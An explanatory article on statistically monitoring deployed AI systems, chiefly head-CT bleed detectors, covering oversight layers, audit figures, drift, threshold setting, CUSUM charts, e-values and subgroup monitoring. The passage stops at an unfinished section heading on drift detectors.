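# Monitoring AI system behaviour against thresholds, legal standards and professional norms

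## What monitoring an AI system in aggregate involves

Aggregate monitoring means repeatedly measuring an AI system's behaviour across many outputs while the system is in use. A doctor who reviews a diagnostic program's suggestion for one patient is checking a single output. To monitor the program in aggregate, the deployer (the organisation that runs it) or the provider (the company that built it) collects thousands of suggestions, calculates a figure such as the share of illnesses missed, and compares it with a benchmark chosen in advance.

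*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines monitoring as the ongoing observation of a system's behaviour and outputs, possibly in aggregated form, against relevant benchmarks. These benchmarks are performance thresholds fixed beforehand, legal standards and professional norms. The definition came from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, and is part of a wider account of human oversight, in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when they find a risk. Monitoring is still needed after a system has been tested for release, because such tests mostly take place in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*).

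One of Gaube and colleagues' examples is software that checks head CT scans for bleeding inside the skull. It marks the suspicious region, gives a probability score and flags the scan so that a radiologist reads it sooner. The radiologist still interprets the scan and signs the report. A missed bleed can delay urgent treatment, and a false flag wastes time and may lead to treatment the patient does not need. Several hospitals and companies have published evaluations of such tools, so real figures are available for this example.

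### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, which differ in what the people in them see and what they can do.

In the real-time layer, the reporting radiologist reviews the software's output on each scan as it arrives, alongside the image and the patient's history. The radiologist can ignore or override a flag, ask for a second opinion, or alert the neurosurgeons. These actions protect that patient but don't change the software.

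Senior radiologists, safety teams and system designers, who make up the systemic layer, do most of the aggregate monitoring. They review how often the software raises alerts, patterns of missed bleeds and false flags, clusters of cases in which radiologists overrode it, and incident reports. They do this on a schedule, such as weekly or monthly, and after an incident or a software update. They can have the software recalibrated or retrained, restrict it to certain patients, or suspend it.

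The compliance layer consists of compliance officers, regulators and accreditation bodies. They work from audit findings, notices of harm, evidence that a hospital is using the software outside its approved purpose, and whatever the other two layers pass on. They judge this information against formal requirements rather than local clinical preference. They can order retraining, restrict use, impose sanctions or withdraw approval.

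People in every layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, in a loop. Suppose a hospital's performance dashboard shows false flags rising. A clinical safety officer assesses how the extra flags affect patients and the radiologists' workload. A governance committee then decides to limit the software to certain patient groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the others and informs the provider. The intervention changes what happens on the wards, so monitoring starts again. Information also moves between layers. For example, a radiologist who keeps overriding the software on scans taken after surgery can report the pattern to the safety team, who have the authority to act on it.

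Gaube and colleagues applied the scheme on paper to four fields (hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology), but did not measure whether organisations that adopt it catch more faults. They did find a practical weakness in the hiring case, where two people were formally responsible for oversight and each might have left it to the other.

### From log to response

Aggregate monitoring starts with a log of the AI system's outputs. The software or the hospital's image archive records each output, ideally with the time, the software version, the hospital site and the patient's age and sex. The IT department and the provider are responsible for keeping the log, and any gap in it affects every later figure. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) evaluated a bleed detector on 29,766 scans from fourteen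 hospitals, but had no count of the scans that the detector failed to process. Any bleed on those scans is therefore counted as neither found nor missed.

Experts can rarely check every output, so the safety or audit team draws a sample. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) describes one such audit at Medica, a British company whose radiologists read urgent scans remotely for hospitals. Over four months the software processed 27,432 eligible head scans from 44 hospitals. An internal audit tool picked 1,416 of them at random, which left 1,315 after duplicates were removed. The team expected bleeding on roughly 8% of scans and chose the sample size to get 100 to 125 scans with bleeding, enough to estimate the detection rate to within about seven percentage points.

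The sample has to include scans that the software did not flag, because every missed bleed is among them. This matters most where no human reads the unflagged scans. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, an article on whether British hospitals could let software sign off normal X-rays by itself, suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the images that the software classified as normal. Waiting for staff to report harm would probably not be enough, because they seldom file such reports about medical devices.

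The next step is to establish ground truth, the correct answer for each sampled case. At Medica, thirty radiologists re-read the sampled scans. Each scan went to one radiologist, and nobody re-read their own work. They saw the software's output before giving a verdict, which may have biased some verdicts towards it. Several people who wrote up the audit also work for the software's provider.

Re-reading is slow and expensive, so many deployers look for a substitute. Flanders and colleagues used nine language models to extract, from the summary of the radiologist's existing report, whether the radiologist had found a bleed. The method scales to tens of thousands of scans, but it has two weaknesses. When two radiologists checked 1,726 of the summaries, mostly ones where the language models and the detector disagreed, they found 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to settle the question. The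 radiologists who wrote the reports had also seen the detector's result, so their findings were not fully independent of it. On the same scans, the detector's Matthews correlation coefficient (a summary of right and wrong answers on which 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance) was 0.52 when one language model read the reports and 0.57 when all nine voted. A hospital that switched from one method to the other halfway through the year would therefore see a change in the detector's score even if its performance had stayed the same.

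With outputs and answers side by side, an analyst counts four kinds of case. The Medica audit gave these figures:

| | Auditor found a bleed | Auditor found none |
|---|---|---|
| Software flagged the scan | 96 true positives | 69 false positives |
| Software did not flag it | 16 false negatives | 1,134 true negatives |

A false positive is a flag on a scan with no bleed, and a false negative is a bleed that the software doesn't flag. Sensitivity is the share of bleeds that the software flags, here 96 out of 112 (85.7%). Specificity is the share of bleed-free scans that it doesn't flag, here 1,134 out of 1,203 (94.3%). A radiologist facing a flag will care more about the positive predictive value, which is the share of flags that are correct, here 96 out of 165 (58.2%).

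Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is a poor measure of performance when the condition is rare. The Medica software was right on 93.5% of scans, but a program that never flagged anything would have been right on 91.5% and missed every bleed.

The analyst then compares the chosen figure with the benchmark, allowing for chance variation in a limited sample, and the people in the systemic layer respond if the figure falls short. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends that monitoring have a clear owner and "stop rules". It warns that many institutions have no lasting arrangement of this kind, so a model can stay in use while its performance declines unnoticed.

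### Baselines and drift

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to test a system's performance. A system fails the first test if its performance has fallen from its baseline, M₀, to its current level, M₁, by more than a tolerated margin τ (M₀ − M₁ > τ). It fails the second if its current performance is below a fixed minimum m (M₁ < m). The two tests can give different results. With a margin of five percentage points and a minimum of 80%, a detector whose sensitivity drops from 92% to 82% fails the first test but passes the second. A detector whose sensitivity has always been 75% passes the first but fails the second.

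The baseline should be measured where the system runs. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) found published sensitivities for commercial bleed detectors ranging from 68.2% to 99.7%. Differences between products explain only part of that range. *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) compared studies of a single product and found sensitivities from 68.2% to 92.3%. A hospital that used the highest published figure as its baseline might raise an alarm on the first day even though nothing had changed.

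Change over time goes by the name of drift. Dolin and colleagues distinguish three forms, according to what moves:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and correct answers stays the same. An ageing population, for example, brings a hospital older patients with more chronic illness.
- Label shift is a change in how common each correct answer is, while cases with a given answer look as they did before. Flu becomes more common in winter, but a patient with flu presents in the same way.
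- Concept drift is a change in the relation itself, so that the same inputs now point to a different answer. A new variant of a disease can do this by altering which symptoms lead to which outcome.

The form of drift affects both how to interpret the monitoring figures and how to repair the system. Label shift can make a system look worse even when its error rates have not changed. At the Geneva University Hospitals, Pedrini and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 84% and a specificity of 94.4%, very close to the Medica figures for a different product. In Geneva, 73% of the flags were correct, against 58% at Medica, almost entirely because bleeding was more common in Geneva (15.4% of scans, against 8.5%). A deployer who tracked only the share of correct flags would mistake a fall in the number of bleeding patients for a fault in the software. Adjusting the score at which the software raises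 a flag can often correct for label shift. Concept drift is harder to fix because the relationships the model learned no longer hold.

Detecting concept drift also requires ground truth, whereas covariate shift can be detected from the inputs alone. Since ground truth often arrives late or never, some deployers monitor inputs and outputs instead. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study on chest X-ray software, describes a system that signals when the rate of positive findings moves outside preset limits. This signal arrives early but does not show whether the software or the patients have changed. In practice, the forms of drift also occur together, and Dolin and colleagues concede that standard tests cannot then separate them.

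### Three kinds of benchmark

Performance thresholds, legal standards and professional norms have different origins, and crossing them has different consequences.

| Benchmark | Who sets it | Form | What a breach obliges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance threshold | The deployer or provider, sometimes on a regulator's terms | A number | Whatever the monitoring plan lays down, usually a review and then restriction or suspension |
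| Legal standard | Legislators, regulators and courts | Mostly words, sometimes a number | Corrective action that the organisation cannot waive, with possible penalties or loss of approval |
| Professional norm | The profession, through codes, guidelines and the practice of its members | Mostly words; a number where someone has measured practitioners | Professional judgement: peer review, a change of practice, or a report to those with authority to act |

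The same result can meet one of these benchmarks and miss another. The software's sensitivity of 84% in Geneva would satisfy a hospital whose threshold was 80%, but it falls short when measured against the profession, because the trainee radiologists on call found 96.4% of the bleeds on the same 2,153 scans. That comparison probably flatters the trainees, because the senior radiologists whose final reports served as ground truth were checking the trainees' drafts and never saw the software's output. It is also not obvious that "as good as a trainee" is the right norm for a tool that works beside one, since the software flagged six of the twelve bleeds that the trainees missed.

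The provider sells the software to help radiologists put urgent scans first. A regulator would want to know whether a hospital was using it for that approved purpose and whether it still performed as certified, so the legal question may not depend on the 84%. Before monitoring can begin, someone has to decide how to measure compliance with a standard like this, and people can dispute that decision, unlike the fact that 84 is more than 80.

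### Faults that no single output shows

Some faults, such as a high error rate, exist only across a set of cases. A radiologist who notices that the software missed a bleed in an eighty-year-old patient cannot tell from that case whether it misses bleeds equally often at all ages or twice as often in older patients. Gaube and colleagues give systematic bias among patient groups as their example of a risk that cannot be seen in individual cases.

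Their hiring example is similar. Software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's fit. Transcription is worse when the sound is poor, and worse still when the applicant's first language is not English, and these errors can lower the score. A hiring manager may notice one garbled transcript and set that score aside. But a technician has to compare ratings across subgroups (parts of the population measured separately) to learn whether applicants whose first language is not English score lower as a group, and a compliance officer then has to judge whether any difference is unfair.

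Aggregation can also hide faults that monitoring is meant to detect. Suppose a tenth of all bleeds occur at one hospital site, and sensitivity there falls from 84% to 64%. If it stays at 84% elsewhere, sensitivity over all sites falls only to 82%, which would breach few thresholds.

Measuring subgroups separately solves this but leaves fewer cases in each group. In Geneva the software found 88.2% of bleeds in patients aged 16 to 49 and 78.9% in those aged 70 and over. That difference would be serious in an emergency department full of elderly patients. But there were only 331 bleeds across all ages, and if the software were equally sensitive at every age, differences this large would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. Pettet and colleagues looked for a link between age and error at Medica and found none, but their audit contained only sixteen missed bleeds, too few to rule out a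 gap as large as the one in Geneva.

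## Theory: when a stream of outputs has crossed a threshold

A monitoring team can only estimate an AI system's true error rate from the cases it has checked, and the estimate varies by chance. The team therefore needs a rule for distinguishing a real decline in performance from a chance rise in errors. Any such rule will sometimes raise a false alarm, and will sometimes miss a real decline or detect it late.

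Suppose a hospital starts using a head-CT tool that initially finds 92% of bleeds, and sets a floor of 88%. The hospital scans 30 heads a day and one in ten shows a bleed, which makes three bleeds a day. Suppose also, optimistically, that radiologists confirm every bleed. Even if the tool's underlying rate stays at 92%, its measured rate will fall below 88% in about one month in ten by chance.

### Where the threshold comes from

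The hospital may have set its floor of 88% by subtracting a tolerance of four percentage points from the baseline of 92%. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) also describes a relative tolerance, which limits how much the error rate may grow as a proportion of its starting level. The tool misses 8% of bleeds at first, so allowing that rate to grow by half would permit 12% and give the same floor of 88%. For a tool that missed only 2% of bleeds at first, the four-point tolerance would permit 6%, while the relative tolerance would permit only 3%.

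The 88% may instead be a fixed specification, taken from a contract, a certificate or a clinical judgement about how many missed bleeds are acceptable.

A third source is a human comparator, which requires the tool to do at least as well as the hospital's own radiologists on the same scans. The human figure is itself an estimate, and it can shift once radiologists start to rely on the tool. The comparison also rests on fewer cases than it seems to, because scans on which both succeed or both fail don't show which is better. In the Geneva data, the trainees and the software differed on about 53 of the 331 bleeds. Only the trainees found 47 of these, and only the software found the other six.

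The hospital can also decide when to investigate by weighing how bad each of its two possible mistakes would be. Let p be the probability, given the evidence so far, that the tool has fallen below the floor. Let M be how bad it would be to leave a failing tool in use, and F how bad it would be to investigate a sound one. Investigating is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means when p is greater than F/(F + M). This threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, if the hospital thinks leaving a failing tool in use is twenty times as bad as a needless review, and 1/3 if it thinks it is only twice as bad.

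Few hospitals could defend exact values for M and F. More modestly, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) recommends that organisations write down how many false and missed alerts they will tolerate, record those that occur, and set a target for the time to detection.

### A baseline that moves with the system

The same guidelines recommend recalibrating thresholds on a regular schedule and after major system changes. That makes sense when a new version has a different normal level of performance, but it is risky when the threshold is a baseline minus a tolerance. Suppose the provider updates the CT tool three times and sensitivity falls by three points each time, to 89%, 86% and 83%. If the hospital measures a new baseline at every update, each fall is within the four-point tolerance and no alarm sounds, although the tool fell below the original 88% threshold at the second update.

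Drug researchers call this slide bio-creep. It happens when each new drug only has to be nearly as good as the last one approved. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for diagnostic software. The manufacturer in the simulation submitted updates that alternately lowered sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25. An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than five points worse on the other. When the regulator compared each update only with the last approved version, the software ended up clearly worse than the original on both measures.

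Comparing updates only with the original version has a different weakness, which is that the software can lose everything it has gained. In a second simulation, updates under this policy improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and better. The policy gave the worst average performance of those that tested updates at all. Feng and colleagues controlled bio-creep by requiring each update to pass a comparison with every previously approved version. Their simulations mostly kept the patient population constant, which no hospital can count on. A hospital that cannot run so many comparisons can still keep a fixed floor alongside the moving baseline, and in the CT example the floor alone would have caught the second update.

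Each new certification also has its own chance of error. If that chance is 5% and the errors are independent, fourteen certifications will more likely than not include at least one that is wrong. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) deals with this by dividing one error budget among all the updates and keeping a single monitor running across them. In simulations on a question-answering system whose operators had swapped in a smaller model, that monitor still detected 88–89% of the declines that followed.

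### How many cases a verdict needs

Dolin and colleagues propose two tests, one for a fall from the baseline and one for a breach of a fixed minimum. Both start from the presumption that the tool is sound. Statisticians call this presumption the null hypothesis and keep it until the data make it implausible.

A tool whose true sensitivity is exactly 88% has fallen by no more than the tolerance and is not below the floor. It satisfies both null hypotheses, so a test at the 5% level will raise no alarm at least 95% of the time. A hospital that wants an alarm when sensitivity has fallen to 88% has to test against 92% instead, with 88% as the lower level it wants to detect.

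It must then choose two error rates. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm if sensitivity is still 92%, and an 80% chance of an alarm if it has fallen to 88%. The second figure is the power of the test. The usual formula for the number of confirmed bleeds, n, is

n = [(1.645 × √(0.92 × 0.08) + 0.842 × √(0.88 × 0.12)) / 0.04]² ≈ 324.

The square roots measure how much the result varies by chance at each level of sensitivity. The 5% false-alarm rate gives 1.645, the 80% power gives 0.842, and 0.04 is the gap between the two levels. With 324 bleeds, the hospital raises the alarm if the tool has missed about 34 or more. The hospital would expect 26 misses at 92% sensitivity and 39 at 88%.

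At three bleeds a day, 324 bleeds take 108 days to accumulate. A tool that caught 88% of bleeds throughout that period would have missed about 13 more than one that caught 92%.

Small changes to the question alter the answer a good deal:

| What the hospital wants to do | Confirmed bleeds needed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Catch a fall from 92% to 88% | 324 | 108 |
| Catch a fall from 92% to 90% | 1,221 | 407 |
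| Show that a tool at 92% is above the 88% floor | 364 | 121 |
| Catch a fall to 84%, presuming the tool is at 88% | 445 | 148 |

The formula also treats the 92% baseline as exactly known. If that baseline came from a sample the same size as the monitoring sample, the hospital would need about 695 bleeds in each.

The 80% power assumes that sensitivity was 88% for the whole 108 days. If sensitivity fell to 88% only halfway through, the better results from the earlier weeks raise the average, and the chance of an alarm drops to about 40%. The hospital would then probably have to wait for the next 108-day period to end.

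### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, does not need a fixed period. The team updates a running score after every confirmed bleed and raises an alarm when the score passes a limit. Industrial statisticians developed the method in the 1950s, and hospitals have since used it to monitor surgery.

The score measures how much better the evidence fits a decline than no decline. If the tool misses a bleed, that result had a probability of 0.12 if sensitivity has fallen to 88% and 0.08 if it is still 92%. The miss is therefore 1.5 times as likely after a decline. A hit has a probability of 0.88 after a decline and 0.92 without one, so it counts slightly against a decline. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of these ratios into addition:

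- each miss adds ln(0.12/0.08) = 0.405
- each hit adds ln(0.88/0.92) = −0.044

About nine hits cancel one miss, so the score tends to rise if the tool misses more than about 9.9% of bleeds and to fall if it misses fewer.

The score never goes below zero. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* (Hubig, Lack and Mansmann, 2020) gives the rule as Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Wₜ), where Wₜ is the weight of the latest result. Without this floor, a tool that performed well for a year would build up a score of about −9.3. If its sensitivity then fell to 88%, the score would take most of another year just to get back to zero.

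Steiner and Woodall (2016), in *Debate*, call this problem building up credit. They compared the CUSUM with a popular surgical chart that adds up expected minus observed deaths and does not stop at zero. In one simulation, more than 90 operations at the expected death rate were followed by six deaths in a row. Just after those deaths, the CUSUM was past its limit in every run, but the surgical chart was past its limit in only 32%. The surgical chart did better when performance was poor from the start, but only for the first 50 or so patients.

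The alarm limit sets the balance between false alarms and detection delay. Its effect is usually described by two averages: the number of cases between false alarms when nothing has changed, and the number of cases from a real change to the alarm. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* calls them the in-control and out-of-control average run lengths. For the CT tool they are roughly as follows:

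| Alarm limit | Bleeds between false alarms | Bleeds needed to detect a fall to 88% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 650 (7 months) | 130 (6 weeks) |
| 3 | 2,300 (25 months) | 230 (11 weeks) |
| 4 | 7,000 (6½ years) | 330 (16 weeks) |

Raising the limit by one point cuts the rate of false alarms to about a third and adds about five weeks to the delay. These delays are calculated for a score that is at zero when the decline begins, so actual delays are usually a little shorter.

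*KAISEN* (2026) found a similar trade-off in simulations with clinical risk models for sixteen diseases. Doubling the limit from four to eight standard deviations cut false alarms from 59 to 11. But the chart then detected 38 of 48 planted shifts instead of 41, and the median delay for detected shifts rose from zero to two monitoring windows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* (Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2024) gives four standard deviations as a common setting for a version of the chart that tracks incoming images and needs no ground truth.

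A limit of 3 gives an average of 25 months between false alarms, but the intervals vary so much that more than a third of hospitals would have a false alarm in their first year. Hubig and colleagues therefore simulate many years in which nothing has changed, record the highest score in each, and choose a limit that only, say, 5% of those years exceed.

They also show that the chart works poorly for small hospitals. Their smallest hospitals treated about seven relevant patients a year, and most of the simulated charts for such hospitals gave no alarm within the year even though performance had got worse. For one group of low-risk patients, the method could produce only a limit of zero, which set off an alarm at every patient. Small declines are hard to detect in larger units too. When Steiner and Woodall raised a death rate from 10% to 12.5%, only 12% of their charts were past the limit a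 hundred patients later. Redesigning the chart to detect a rise of exactly that size increased this to 15%.

### Adjusting for difficult cases

The basic chart treats every bleed as equally hard to find. If a nearby trauma centre closes and the hospital receives more patients with tiny bleeds, the tool will miss more bleeds and the score will climb, even though the tool is no worse.

Risk adjustment gives each case its own expected probability of a miss, pₜ, from a model built before monitoring begins. For a bleed, the model might use the bleed's size and location. The chart is designed to detect an increase in the odds of a miss by a given factor, R. The weights become ln(R/(1 − pₜ + R pₜ)) for a miss and ln(1/(1 − pₜ + R pₜ)) for a hit. A fall in sensitivity from 92% to 88% corresponds to R = 1.57, and with pₜ = 0.08 the formulas give the same weights as before, 0.405 and −0.044.

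The weights vary when some cases are harder than others. Missing an obvious bleed that the tool is expected to miss only 2% of the time adds 0.44, while missing a tiny one that it is expected to miss 30% of the time adds only 0.29. Finding the tiny bleed subtracts 0.16, about fourteen times as much as finding the obvious one.

The adjustment depends on the accuracy of the risk model, and it can hide faults in the tool as well as correct for bad luck. Suppose the tool has always missed more bleeds in older patients, and the hospital includes age in the risk model. The chart will then treat those extra misses as expected. It can still show that the tool is getting worse for older patients, but not that it was worse for them from the start.

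### Looking again and again

The 324-bleed test keeps its 5% false-alarm rate only if the team runs it once, at the sample size it chose beforehand. Dashboards make it easy to check every week. If the team ran a separate 5% test on each week's scans, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 weeks would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%, even if the tool never changed. Re-testing the cumulative total each week raises the false-alarm rate more slowly, because successive totals share most of their data, but a team that keeps testing indefinitely will eventually get a false alarm.

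Operators often monitor a language model by having a second one, the judge, score its outputs. They can check the judge by re-testing the gap between its scores and human ones after each new observation. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) found that re-testing at the 5% level gave a false alarm in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another, even though nothing in the streams had changed.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the looks. With 20 looks, each test may have a false-alarm rate of only 0.25%. A single test that strict would need about 670 bleeds, instead of 324, to detect the fall to 88% with the same power. The team must also decide in advance how many looks it will take, or give later looks ever smaller shares of the error. Podkopaev and Ramdas object that the correction ignores the overlap between successive tests and so needlessly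 loses power.

Anytime-valid methods control the overall error across any number of looks at the data. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) presents the idea as a betting game. A statistician starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each observation before seeing it. The bets must make no profit on average if the null hypothesis is true, so steady growth in wealth is evidence against that hypothesis.

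For the CT tool, a suitable bet multiplies the statistician's wealth by 1.5 after a miss and by 0.957 after a hit. If the tool still misses 8% of bleeds, the average multiplier is 0.08 × 1.5 + 0.92 × 0.957 = 1, so the statistician gains nothing in the long run. If it misses 12%, the average multiplier is 1.02 and the wealth tends to grow. The wealth at any moment is an e-value.

The guarantee comes from an inequality that the French mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939. The probability that the wealth ever exceeds 1/α is at most α, according to *E-values as statistical evidence* (2026). For a 5% error rate, the team raises the alarm when the wealth reaches 20, and it can check the wealth after every scan for as long as monitoring continues. According to *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022), Ville called the result the theorem of gamblers' ruin. It implies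 that a gambler who starts with one unit has little chance of winning everything the casino owns.

The multipliers are the likelihood ratios used in the CUSUM. The logarithm of the wealth is therefore the CUSUM score without the floor at zero, and a wealth of 20 corresponds to a score of 3.0. If the tool is at 88% from the first day, the wealth reaches 20 after about 330 bleeds on average. This is close to the 324 bleeds that the fixed test needs, and the team can check the results every day.

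But removing the stop at zero brings back the problem of credit. After a good year the wealth would be about one ten-thousandth, and a later decline would take more than a year to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard solution, starting a new test at every time point and raising the alarm when any of the tests does. With these bets, that procedure is the CUSUM. It loses the lifetime guarantee, since a CUSUM that runs for long enough will raise a false alarm. The replacement guarantee is only that false alarms will be at least 1/α cases apart on average, which is 20 bleeds when α is 5%. The actual average for the CT tool is far better, about 2,300 bleeds, but calculating it requires assumptions about how often the tool misses when nothing is wrong.

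### Confidence sequences

The betting example needed a specific decline to bet on, whereas Podkopaev and Ramdas work with ranges of plausible values. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one chosen sample size. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that they all contain the true value.

In their procedure, the team first calculates an upper limit for the baseline error rate from a labelled sample. It then updates a lower limit for the current error rate as new answers arrive, and raises the alarm when this lower limit exceeds the baseline's upper limit plus the tolerance. If the error rate has not risen by more than the tolerance, the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most the limit the team chose, such as 5%. This holds even if the patients keep changing, provided the cases are independent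 and the measure of error is bounded.

The method is meant to avoid flagging harmless drift. In one experiment, Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network to read handwritten digits and then distorted the images. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down consistently pushed the error rate above the tolerance, though to a human reader this was arguably the mildest distortion they tried.

This caution makes the alarm harder to trigger. With a baseline sample of 1,000 cases, their upper limit in one simulation was about 2.5 points above the measured error rate. If the CT tool's baseline carried the same margin, the alarm would sound only when the lower limit for the miss rate passed 8 + 2.5 + 4 = 14.5%, so sensitivity would have to be demonstrably below 85.5% rather than 88%.

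When performance varies over time, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, so it can be slow to detect a decline. Suppose the tool runs at 92% for a year and then drops to 80%. Even if the hospital knew every figure exactly, the average miss rate would not pass 12% for another six months. A team that wants to catch late declines has to restart the average from time to time, and each restart uses up some of the permitted error.

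The method also depends on ground truth. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce the number of expert answers needed. A second model labels most of the cases, and a small set of expert answers corrects for its errors. The false-alarm guarantee holds however poor the second model is, but a poor one brings little or no gain in speed. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library with a similar monitor for weekly batches. The monitor's guarantee is only approximate, and each batch must contain enough expert answers for the approximation to work.

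Li also ran a monitor based on e-values on the streams where repeated testing had raised so many false alarms. This monitor gave a false alarm in 3% of the unchanged streams. When Li replaced the judge with a newer and slightly more lenient model, the monitor detected the change in 97% of runs on one dataset and 83% on the other. A method closely related to the CUSUM, calibrated to a similar false-alarm rate, detected it in 8% and 40%. The comparison favours Li's own method, whose settings Li chose to suit the task, but the same settings worked on the second dataset without adjustment.

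After any alarm, someone has to work out what changed. A falling score may mean that the system got worse or that the judge got stricter. To tell these apart, Li had the judge repeatedly re-score 200 fixed items that humans had already graded. The monitored system can't affect those scores, so a change in them must come from the judge. The check has to be frequent enough. With only 50 items, re-scored a quarter as often, the monitor wrongly identified the system as the cause in at least 80% of the runs where the real cause was an artificially harsher judge.

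*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) proposes using CUSUM charts to track the rate at which clinicians disagree with an automated judge. An alarm should lead to a review of the judge, the clinical system, the scoring rules and the mix of cases, because any of them could have caused it.

### Many monitors at once

A hospital that tracks sensitivity separately for several sites, age groups and scanners is running many tests even if it looks only once. With twenty independent monitors, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%, the same as for twenty weekly tests.

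The Bonferroni correction works here too. It limits the family-wise error rate, which is the chance of even one false alarm. That is a sensible aim if a single alarm suspends the tool. If an alarm only prompts someone to look at the data, the hospital may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of alarms that are false.

The standard procedure starts from each monitor's p-value, the probability of a result at least as bad if nothing has changed. The analyst ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 × 1/20, the second with 0.05 × 2/20, and so on. The analyst then finds the last p-value that is within its limit and raises an alarm for that monitor and all those ranked before it. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.012. Their limits are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.010, so the analyst raises an alarm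 for only the first three monitors, provided no later p-value is within its limit. Under the Bonferroni correction, the limit would be 0.0025 for every monitor, and only the first would raise an alarm.

Dolin and colleagues recommend versions of this procedure that work on continuing streams, including one that uses e-values instead of p-values. The procedure limits the share of bad decisions, and that limit becomes easier to meet if someone adds many easy good ones. Feng and colleagues had to close this loophole in their work on software updates, where a manufacturer could inflate the total number of approvals by switching back and forth between two nearly equal versions. They measured bad approvals against the number of proven improvements instead.

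### When reviewers find nothing

Some failures are so rare that the team may find none in its sample. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the rule of three: after n outputs with no failures, the 95% upper limit for the failure rate is about 3/n.

Suppose radiologists re-read 300 scans that the CT tool did not flag and find no missed bleeds. The rate of missed bleeds among unflagged scans could still be as high as 1%, which at the hospital's volume of about 26 unflagged scans a day would be one missed bleed every four days. A tool with 92% sensitivity misses bleeds at almost exactly that rate, so the clean sample is very weak evidence that the tool does better than its baseline.

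Rarer harms require much larger samples. Ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 reviewed outputs without a single failure. Developers of self-driving cars need so many miles to prove that the cars are safe for the same reason. One failure in the sample raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n. The rule also assumes that reviewers recognise every failure, and the limit doubles if they catch only half.

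### What an average can hide

Even when they work as intended, all of these methods can miss a serious decline if the team applies them only to the total. A total can dilute a decline at one hospital site, and it can hide a decline completely if results improve for other patients. Suppose an update raises the CT tool's sensitivity from 92% to 93% for 90% of patients with bleeds and lowers it from 92% to 83% for the other 10%. The overall sensitivity is still 0.9 × 93% + 0.1 × 83% = 92%, so a test on the total could not detect the decline, however much data the team collected.

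Li deliberately introduced declines in output quality in an experiment. When quality fell on only one topic, a monitor that pooled all the topics never detected a mild decline, even when the stronger judge scored 30% of the outputs. Separate monitors for each topic detected it on the same budget, though not in every run.

Monitoring each group separately is slow, however. The affected group in the CT example has about one bleed every three days. Detecting the fall to 83%, with the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, takes about 72 confirmed bleeds, or 240 days. This assumes the hospital already knows which group to watch. If it watches twenty groups of that size and applies the Bonferroni correction, it needs 144 bleeds in the affected group, which takes 480 days.

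Dolin and colleagues suggest two ways to look for affected groups without naming them in advance. The first is to test whether the pattern of right and wrong answers across all types of patient has changed, even if the overall rate has not. The second is to search for the group with the largest fall in performance, subject to a minimum size. They list this search as an open problem, partly because there are seldom enough confirmed answers. The largest fall among hundreds of possible groups will also look alarming by chance, so the hospital needs fresh cases to confirm any result. Regulators sometimes choose the groups and the permitted gap themselves, as the four-fifths rule does for hiring in the United States. The deployer then doesn't have to search for groups, but must still wait for enough cases.

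## Controlled tests of automatic drift detectors

Deployers who cannot get confirmed answers in time for the charts and tests in the previous section often monitor the inputs, the numbers inside the model, or the outputs instead, because they can measure these immediately. None of these is the error rate, so someone has to work out what an alarm means. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, call a change detectable if a statistical test can tell the new data from the old, relevant if it alters the model's outputs, and harmful if it worsens a chosen measure of performance.

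A change can have one of these properties without the others. To find out which properties a monitor responds to, researchers alter the data on purpose or replay a known event, then record which alarms go off.

### What the substitutes measure

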